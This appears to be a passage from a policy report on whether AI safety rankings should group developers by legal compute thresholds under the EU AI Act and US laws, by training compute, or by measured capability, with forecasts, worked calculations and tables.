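SaferAI's ratings fit the size explanation somewhat better. Magic and Cohere, two of the smaller companies, scored 11% and 8%, with only Naver, a South Korean internet company, between them. But Nvidia, which has far more money, scored only 16%. G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, after Anthropic and OpenAI. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to be careful with that result. G42's score may also mean that a company can get a fairly good rating with some expert help and without a large safety department.

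Many low marks in the AI Safety Index seem to reflect companies' choices more than their means. If lack of staff were the main problem, small companies should fall furthest behind on the indicators that take the most work and do reasonably well on the easy ones, but the index doesn't show that pattern. Mistral got an F for governance and Anthropic got a B, though governance includes steps that need few people, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. Publishing a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, takes almost no work, yet Google DeepMind and Meta don't do it. Companies don't differ on some of the most demanding work, because none of the nine ran trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. This evidence is rough because the institute publishes grades by category, not by indicator.

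Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between them. Mistral is smaller than Google, but it also ignored the survey, releases downloadable models and has leaders who play down extreme risks. Because the institute chooses companies mostly by capability, the index includes no developers of small models, such as Sarvam AI, for which the case for a separate table is strongest.

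The scores also measure a company's practices, not the danger of its models. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Mythos model from Anthropic, the company at the top of the table, found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. Mistral, at the bottom, could still pose less risk if its models are much weaker. To judge whether a single table is fair to Mistral, readers would need the institute to publish a measure of each model's dangerous capabilities next to the company's grade.

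## Where do laws draw the line, and who is above it?

None of these rankings has separate tables for larger and smaller developers, but several governments already sort AI models into tiers, and a ranking could use the same dividing lines. A legal line is public, and nobody could accuse the compilers of choosing it to suit a particular company. Developers near it also have a legal reason to work out which side they are on. But lawmakers draw these lines to decide who has to do what, which is more like choosing the indicators that apply to a company than choosing which companies to compare.

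### The European Union's two lines

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do and sets no compute threshold, so the European Commission added one in its guidelines. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

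The Commission describes 10^23 as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The 6ND formula shows how much data that is:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

This is about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission first proposed a lower figure, 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick. It raised the figure because its example models below 10^23 were university and non-profit research projects, which it didn't think the Act should cover.

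The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only a guide. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, and a smaller model is general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks. By compute alone, Sarvam-1 falls below the threshold and IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro Base falls above it.

Providers above this line must document how they built the model, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models can skip much of the documentation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

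The higher line, at 10^25 FLOP, concerns "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Providers in this tier must also test their models for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They lose the open-source exemptions too, so crossing the line adds more obligations for an open developer than for a closed one.

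Under the Act, a model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test. The Commission says the required capability level will rise as the best models improve, but the compute threshold is fixed, so the gap between the two grows over time. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP according to Kumar and Manning, or five times the threshold. By early 2025, Epoch AI estimates, xAI had trained a model with more than ten times the threshold.

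Companies that modify someone else's model can become providers too if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so very few companies that adapt it will qualify.

The Commission gained the power to enforce all this on 2 August 2026. According to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it can demand information, ask for access to a model to test it, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

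Providers whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Two companies with models above 10^25 FLOP can have different legal duties today because one released its model earlier. There is little reason to copy this grace period in a safety ranking that borrows the EU's tiers, since releasing a model before the deadline doesn't make it safer.

### Getting out of the upper tier, and being put into it

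A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider arrived at it.

The provider can argue in the same notification that its model doesn't belong in the upper tier. It might show benchmark results well below those of the leading models, or forecasts of such results if training isn't finished. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission considers how far above the line the model is. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. A provider that wins is released from them, but must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

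A provider can't leave the upper tier by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that the underlying risk remains. This seems right, since otherwise a company could adopt the safeguards the upper tier requires, use them to leave the tier, and then have no legal obligation to keep them.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and how many people use the model. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

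DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training run used just under 10^25 FLOP, so the model may fall outside the presumption. The Commission could still designate it if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models.

Under this procedure, false inclusions can be corrected by contesting the classification, and false exclusions by designation. But the Commission has to examine each case, and a ranking that used only the Act's 10^25 threshold would lack these corrections.

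### The American line at 10^26

American lawmakers have mostly set the line ten times higher, at 10^26 training operations. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than that, or with more than 10^23 operations if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Both thresholds were meant to apply only until the Department of Commerce wrote its own definition, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

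*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a law paper, points out a difference between the order's line and the EU's. The EU presumes that a model past 10^25 belongs in the upper tier, but a model below that line can still be placed there. Under the order's reporting rule, a general-purpose model was covered if and only if it passed 10^26.

The same paper follows the definition in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that it would likely perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many. The final version dropped the performance test and covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

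Changing an "or" to an "and" reversed the purpose of the second test, from covering powerful models that the compute threshold would miss to sparing developers with small budgets. Suppose that in a few years a developer can match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the compute. Only the May version would cover the new model. If the price of training with 10^26 operations instead fell to $20 million, the May version would cover every such model and the final version would cover none.

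Newsom signed a different bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. IBM earns far more than that, but a model the size of Granite 4.0 Micro Base wouldn't bring it under the law, because revenue only matters for developers already above the compute line.

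New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way. Sexton says both state laws protect whistleblowers and require incident reports and transparency reports with risk assessments. Neither law explicitly allows regulators to add a model below the line because of its capabilities, as the EU's does, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be outside both unless it used an enormous amount of compute after pre-training.

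| Law | Quantity and level | What it classifies | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower line | more than 10^23 FLOP, and generates language, images or video (a guide only) | model | documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, higher line | more than 10^25 FLOP (the provider can contest it) | model | also testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
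| EU AI Act, designation | capabilities or impact equal to the most advanced models' | model | same as the higher line |
| California SB 53 | a model above 10^26 operations | developer | transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| California SB 53, large developers | the same, and revenue above $500 million | developer | also a published risk framework |
| New York RAISE Act | a model above 10^26 operations | developer | transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection |
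| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | model | reports to the federal government |

Training compute is measured per model, but SB 53 uses it to classify companies. The law covers a whole company if it trains a single model above 10^26 operations, however many smaller ones it also trains. Under the EU's approach, a provider with one model above 10^25 operations and ten below has the extra duties only for the one above. The Californian rule would be easier to copy in a ranking that grades companies.

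### Who is above each line?

Regulators have published little about which companies are in which tier. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, and a ranking could use that list directly. But the Commission's account of its new powers refers only to "the most advanced models" without naming any. According to the news site Arab48 in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was reviewing answers about safety measures from more than 30 companies in October 2026, some of them Chinese, but didn't identify the companies.

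The best public counts come from Epoch AI's database. Around July 2025, it contained at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Sexton gives Epoch's count above 10^25 as at least 30 by June 2025, with only a handful thought to be above 10^26. Kumar and Manning put the number above 10^26 at two in April 2025. So in mid-2025, roughly one in seven models known to exceed the EU's lower line of 10^23 also exceeded its higher line of 10^25.

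These counts include only models that Epoch considers notable, which means they are widely cited, expensive to train, heavily used, state of the art or historically important. The cost criterion is $1 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost $7 million, so models above the EU's higher line should usually qualify on cost alone. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, so a model just above the lower line has to qualify some other way. The count of 201 is therefore probably much less complete than the count of 30.

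Only a few developers can be placed with much confidence. Meta is above 10^25 by its own figure of 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, and the Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*. Google is also above 10^25 if the estimate for Gemini Ultra is roughly right. xAI is above 10^26 by Epoch's estimate for Grok-3.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and what they changed afterwards. This part of the Act requires only upper-tier providers to report serious incidents, so the questions suggest that the Commission places both companies in that tier. They don't prove it, and they give no information about either company's compute.

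Sorting developers by legal thresholds also gives a different group from the one people usually mean by "frontier". Sexton lists seven frontier models as of May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model is V4, and even its larger version may be below every threshold in the table except the EU's lowest. A ranking that used 10^26 to select frontier developers would probably leave out at least one company that most observers would expect to see.

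Even the Commission depends heavily on what companies tell it. In November 2026 several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent EU leaders an open letter. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results, Uuk reports. A ranking that used the EU's tiers would also depend on those declarations.

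### How many models will cross?

Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will be above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26, their median is 81, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

They start from the total compute used for AI. Past data on training suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while another forecast gave 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight:

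(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

They then assumed that 40% of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

Their forecast for a line that moves with the largest run stays at 14 to 16 models a year, and the reason is largely built into the method. Suppose the largest model takes 20% of all training compute, and the average model within a factor of ten of it uses a third as much. The number of models in that group is then:

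0.9 ÷ (0.2 ÷ 3) ≈ 13.5

The calculation doesn't use total compute. If total compute quadruples and the shares stay the same, every model gets bigger but the group stays the same size. The forecast is stable because Kumar and Manning expect the shares to stay roughly stable, but they are quite unsure what the shares are. They let the largest model take anything from 5% to 50% of training compute in their 2020–2023 test, and the 90% interval for the size of the group runs from 6 to 35 models. Compilers who adopted a moving line could reasonably hope that the upper tier wouldn't keep growing, but they couldn't count on it having 15 models.

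It is too early to judge the forecast. Going from 30 models in April 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028 means about three new models a month on average, with fewer in the early years because Kumar and Manning expect the pace to increase. The count of at least 30 in June 2025 fits the forecast but comes too soon to test it, and Sexton was still using that count in May 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. If that happened, growth would match or exceed the forecast pace.

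The number of models that fall under the EU's rules could be higher or lower. Some models above the line are available only in China, and some companies may decide not to offer a model in Europe because of the rules. But companies that heavily modify models can also come under the rules. When Kumar and Manning wrote, it was unclear whether image and video generators would count. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally include those that work from text.

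The forecasts also suggest that the difference between the European and American lines will matter less as training runs grow, because a larger share of the models that cross the lower line will also cross the higher one. In April 2025, about 7% of the models above 10^25 were also above 10^26. Kumar and Manning's medians imply a share of 49% by the end of 2028, and the projections Sexton cites, of 357 models above 10^25 and 239 above 10^26, imply 67% by 2030. These figures come from different forecasts, so the exact progression isn't reliable, but the upward trend is clear.

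### Should the EU raise its line?

The AI Act includes a way to update its 10^25 threshold when it goes out of date. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art". It can do this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without the need for a new one.

In July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and having a mechanism for rebutting it. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

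The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six reports in October 2025. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), their subjects included compute thresholds, safety benchmarks, how widely a model is used, and how to identify high-impact capabilities. So the Commission's researchers were studying other ways to sort models as well as compute thresholds.

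An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) adds that it was uncertain whether the lower-priority items would go ahead that year. By April the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, though experts and EU governments had urged it to.

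The threshold was still 10^25 when amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. So the Commission began enforcing the upper tier in August at the original threshold. In November it presented a review of technological developments to member states, but Uuk's summary of the meeting mentions no decision on the threshold.

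The Act's wording gives some support to a higher line. The upper tier is for models that match the most advanced ones, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 uses much less compute than the leading models. For example, Meta compared Llama 3.1 405B to GPT-4, a model from 2023. A line at 10^26 would automatically take Llama 3.1 405B out of the upper tier.

But the same change would move DeepSeek-V4-Pro from just below the line to about a factor of ten below it, although it is probably the stronger of the two models. The Commission would then have to rely on designation to catch such efficient models. Raising the line makes more sense if the Commission is prepared to use that power often, and the low priority it gave to the criteria for systemic risk suggests it may not be.

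## Does training compute group comparable developers?

The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold puts Llama 3.1 405B in the upper tier and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the lower one, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the stronger model. People compiling a comparison could tolerate one such mismatch, but if there are many, a compute threshold groups developers that share little besides the size of their largest training run.

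### Why compute makes a good first filter

Heim and Koessler favour compute partly because a regulator can use it before there is a model to test. Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. For example, a cloud company can confirm a customer's usage without seeing the model's design or data.

Training compute is expensive, so a high compute threshold mostly picks out companies that can afford extra requirements. Compute is also hard to fake, because a developer that uses less of it with the same algorithms gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer might lower its model's score on a particular test without making the model much weaker in practice.

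A ranking benefits from only some of the advantages of measuring training compute. Its compilers mostly grade companies that have already released their models, so early measurement hardly matters to them, and they can't make a cloud company open its records. They most need a close link between compute and capability.

Training compute and capability have looked fairly closely linked among the leading models. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article defending thresholds on the AI news site Transformer, describes frontier models as arriving in waves, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 having roughly equal capabilities and using similar amounts of compute. Test scores mostly support this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on one capability scale. GPT-4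 scores 1.60 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81. The leading models improve by about 0.55 a year, so the gap is only four or five months of progress.

Without compute as a cheap filter, someone would have to run expensive tests for dangerous abilities on every new model. According to Transformer, this would probably put many start-ups out of business.

### Why critics reject it

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support a fixed threshold. She cites small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best scores from models under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker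 attributes these gains partly to cleaner training data, training small models on the output of stronger ones, and better post-training.

These examples compare parameters, though, and compute depends on the amount of training data too. By the 6ND formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

A model with 180 billion parameters would reach the same total after 0.67 trillion tokens. A small model can therefore take as much compute to train as one more than 20 times its size. Hooker's examples are a good argument against sorting developers by parameter count, but a weaker one against sorting them by compute.

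She also objects that two models with equal compute fall in the same class even if only one has had safety training. This objection applies better to laws than to rankings, because a safety ranking should assign developers to tiers by what they are able to build, then grade them on what they did to make it safe.

A single compute threshold only makes sense for developers that build the same kind of model. A model that covers many languages needs more compute than a single-language model to be equally good in any one of them, so a developer that serves many languages could end up in the upper tier with a weaker model. Specialised biological tools generally take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, so their developers would stay in the lower tier however dangerous the tools were.

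*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the language model developer Cohere, draws heavily on Hooker's essay. Hooker led Cohere's research lab at the time, so the two aren't independent opinions. The paper adds a comparison with medicine, where a threshold for low birth weight works because the link between weight and harm is clear and well evidenced. Cohere argues that compute has no such link to harm, since risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and how people use the model.

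Cohere has a mixed interest in the outcome. It made Aya 23 and Command R, two of the small models that Hooker cites as beating Falcon 180B, so it gains if people believe that small models rival large ones. But regulators who believed this would also have reason to scrutinize small models more closely.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the threshold's purpose as a first filter, which can be crude. That is a good answer for a law that follows the filter with a closer review, but not for a ranking that has no second stage.

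### How closely does compute predict scores?

The most detailed evidence comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation is:

log-odds of the score = constant + b × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

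The log-odds is the natural logarithm of s / (1 − s), where s is the score. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, the developer effect captures how well one company uses its compute, and the model effect is whatever remains.

Across all 809 models, b is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. But compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, or 45% among ten major developers. Much of the rest is specific to individual models. Even after the equation accounts for the developer and the period, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

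The equation also converts a developer's advantage into compute. For Microsoft, with a developer effect of 1.407:

10^(1.407 ÷ 0.789) ≈ 60

At equal training compute, a Microsoft model scores as if it had been trained with about 60 times as much compute as a small developer's model. The factor for DeepSeek is 2.3, the lowest of the ten developers. A Microsoft model would therefore score like a DeepSeek model trained with 26 times as much compute.

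These factors are a poor basis for sorting companies. The factors for DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't statistically distinguishable from no advantage, and Microsoft's may partly reflect training that suits this kind of test. Still, equal compute would mean equal capability only if the estimated differences between developers were greatly exaggerated.

Mertens and colleagues also report a figure that gives compute a much larger role, attributing 80–90% of performance at the frontier to it. They got this figure by breaking down the scores of Llama 2 70B, the best model from the first part of their period, and GPT-4.5, the best from the last part. They estimate that GPT-4.5 took nearly 5,000 times as much compute. The comparison is good evidence that compute drove progress over those years, but weak evidence about two leading developers in the same year. In the larger half of the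 major developers' models, b falls to 0.47, so ten times the compute would lift a model from 50% to only about 61%.

Compute may predict a model's potential better than its actual performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score developers can reach after post-training with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks, this maximum depends almost entirely on compute and has stayed fairly stable over time. This is compatible with the wide scatter in the other study, since many models fall short of what their compute allows. If so, low compute is fairly good evidence that a model is weak, while high compute is poorer evidence that a model is strong. A compute threshold would then cause more false inclusions than false exclusions, at least among models of the same age and type.

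### The same compute buys more each year

As algorithms and data improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability. Suppose the requirement falls threefold a year. Three years later, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes:

10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

If it falls sixfold a year:

10^25 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22

The second figure is slightly less than the compute used to train Sarvam-1. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 would soon miss small developers whose models are as capable as those it was meant to cover.

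Both rates have some support. Mertens and colleagues find that shared progress cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold a year.

Neither number is reliable. Ho and colleagues give a range for the yearly gain from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50 times. To get it, they had to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the training method stays the same, and they had enough data for only three families of Meta models, which gave yearly gains of about 5, 4 and 20 times. A gain of 50 times a year would cut the requirement to 8 × 10^19 FLOP after three years, which a single A100 chip could perform in about three days. A gain anywhere near that large is hard to believe, but the data don't rule it out.

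The gains may not be steady either. Mertens and colleagues found no further shared improvement after the middle period of their study, late 2023 to mid-2024. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports stable ceilings, which fit poorly with fast gains.

Efficiency gains that all developers share don't change their order at any one time, but they distort comparisons between models of different ages. DeepSeek released V4-Pro a little under two years after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and pre-trained it with about a quarter of the compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it would have fallen about sevenfold by then. DeepSeek therefore didn't need to be unusually efficient to beat Llama with less compute. If compilers place each company by the largest model it has ever trained, some companies will be in the upper tier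 because of old models that newer models trained with less compute have overtaken.

It is unclear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall as training becomes more efficient. Heim and Koessler point out that lowering it would keep it at the same level of capability. But cheaper training also allows more small developers to reach a given threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

### What a count of initial training misses

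GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was the first main GPT model to break the pattern of ever larger training runs. It probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet GPT-5 is clearly the better model. It scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference of about a year's progress at the frontier.

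Changes in post-training explain this. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. They then found better ways to train models to reason through problems before answering. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use these methods to get the same performance with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate and depends on the test used to measure performance.

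OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development, including experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5's smaller training run didn't mean that OpenAI had become a smaller developer.

The training total also leaves out the computing a model does each time someone asks it a question. This increases when the model writes out a long chain of reasoning, produces several answers and keeps the best, or looks things up in a collection of documents. Heim and Koessler accept that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, but they doubt that such improvements let a model overtake one with orders of magnitude more pre-training. They suggest a safety margin of about tenfold, which Epoch AI's example would use up entirely.

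Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute at less than three times that of GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 very probably used much more. With a generous allowance for reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 2.22, slightly ahead of GPT-4.5. A compute threshold between the two would therefore put GPT-4.5 in the upper tier despite its lower score.

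GPT-4.5 does beat the previous Claude, from October 2024, on the same scale, by 2.09 to 1.97, but it may be worse at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI itself thought so. Meta had a similar disappointment with Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform its rivals' best models.

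Reasoning models also weaken the evidence for grouping developers by training compute. Mertens and colleagues left these models out because they had no data on how much compute the models use while reasoning. When they added ten reasoning models as a check, training compute remained the largest factor at the frontier but mattered less. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The most detailed study of compute and scores therefore mostly excludes the kind of model that a safety ranking would focus on.

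Counting post-training compute would fix part of the problem. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave it out because it was usually around 1% of the total. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% would match pre-training in eight months, and a count of pre-training alone would then miss half the total. This growth is partly why Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

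### Estimates near a line

Sorting models by training compute assumes that the compilers know how much compute each model took, but many developers don't publish this figure. Suppose an outside estimate is 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP and could be wrong by a factor of two either way. The true figure is then between 0.4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^25, so the compilers can't tell which side of a 10^25 threshold the model is on. If that range is a 90% interval, and overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, the model has about a 30% chance of being above the threshold.

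| Possible error, either way | Clearly below 10^25 if the estimate is under | Clearly above 10^25 if the estimate is over |
|---|---|---|
| factor of 2 | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| factor of 10 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The last three rows use Epoch AI's error margins for its estimates, which depend on how much the developer discloses. With the widest margin, the compilers can't assign a tier to any model whose estimate falls in a range where the highest value is nearly 1,000 times the lowest.

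Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of about 14. Mertens and colleagues use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, based on unofficial estimates of the model's size and training data. Epoch AI gives rough costs instead, $200 million in its illustration and somewhat under $500 million in a note. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, these come to about 3 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^26. All three estimates are far enough above 10^26 that, despite the disagreement, GPT-4.5 would be in the upper tier under either the European or the American line.

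Accepting only official compute figures would avoid guesswork but reward secrecy. In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, the only model available in the EU with an official report of more than 10^25 FLOP was Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection AI. The evidence that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra had exceeded that amount came from outside estimates. A ranking based on official reports would have put Inflection AI in the upper tier and left out OpenAI and Google.

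### One run, a year's total or chips owned

Even perfect figures would leave the question of which compute to count, because different measures can put the same companies in a different order.

The largest training run is only a small part of a developer's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million went on the final training runs for models it released, such as GPT-4.5. Most of the rest went on work such as experiments and generating training data. A competitor that learns from the results could build a similar model for a fraction of the full cost. The largest run is therefore a better guide than total compute to who already has a powerful model, though total compute probably better predicts who will develop the next one.

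xAI's position changes a great deal between these measures. Its Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, and Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. By largest run, then, xAI was level with OpenAI in 2025 or a little ahead. By total compute that year, it was probably last of the five leading labs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which uses the company's later name, SpaceXAI.

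| Measure | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest run, to September 2025 | slightly less than Grok 4 (GPT-4.5) | about $500 million (Grok 4) |
| Total compute in 2025 | well ahead of Anthropic | probably fifth of five leading labs |
| Chips | owned few or none in 2024 | its parent company rents some capacity to rivals |

Chip ownership is the worst guide of the three. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI owned little or no AI computing in 2024 and rented what it used. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a count of its chips would include computing that its competitors use.

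Total compute can also go out of date within a year. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in 2025, but it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. A tier based on last year's total could easily separate two companies that are now about the same size.

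### How wide a gap is wide enough?

The study by Mertens and colleagues allows a rough answer. Take two models that the same developer released in the same period. Efficiency varies by a factor of 41 between the 10th and 90th percentiles. If it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the difference in efficiency between two random models has a standard deviation of 0.89 powers of ten. The chance that the model with more compute also scores higher is then:

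| Difference in compute | Chance that the larger run gives the higher score |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 63% |
| 3 times | 70% |
| 10 times | 87% |
| 100 times | 99% |

These percentages are only a guide. They are probably too high for models from different companies, because companies also differ in efficiency and the percentages don't account for errors in the compute estimates. They may be too low for companies' flagship models, since the data also include specialised models that do badly on a general test.

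A hundredfold difference in training compute is enough to separate developers with some confidence, as long as their models are of the same kind and roughly the same age. Meta and Sarvam AI differ by a factor of about 800, well above that level. A tenfold difference, like the one between the European and American thresholds, is less convincing because reasoning training alone might make up for it.

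Training compute is least useful for sorting the leading developers. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4 did. A compute threshold within that range would put close competitors in different tiers for little reason.

There may be no wide gap further down where compilers could draw the line instead. Epoch AI's counts from mid-2025 put roughly 170 models within a factor of 100 below the EU's higher line. Without such a gap, any line in that range will separate some developers whose compute is nearly the same.

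## Does measured capability group them better?

A capability score avoids the mismatch that a compute threshold creates between Meta and DeepSeek. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 149 and Llama 3.1 405B at 129. Their 90% intervals are almost 17 points apart, so any threshold from 131 to 147 would put DeepSeek's stronger model in the upper tier.

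The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from a non-profit that AI companies fund, calls capability thresholds a compromise because capability is more directly linked to risk than compute is, and easier to measure than risk itself. But the brief leaves open how to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and most of the problems with capability thresholds come from making that decision.

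### Votes, test scores and task length

Arena converts its visitors' votes into ratings like those of chess players. If two models have ratings A and B, the first model's expected share of the votes is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

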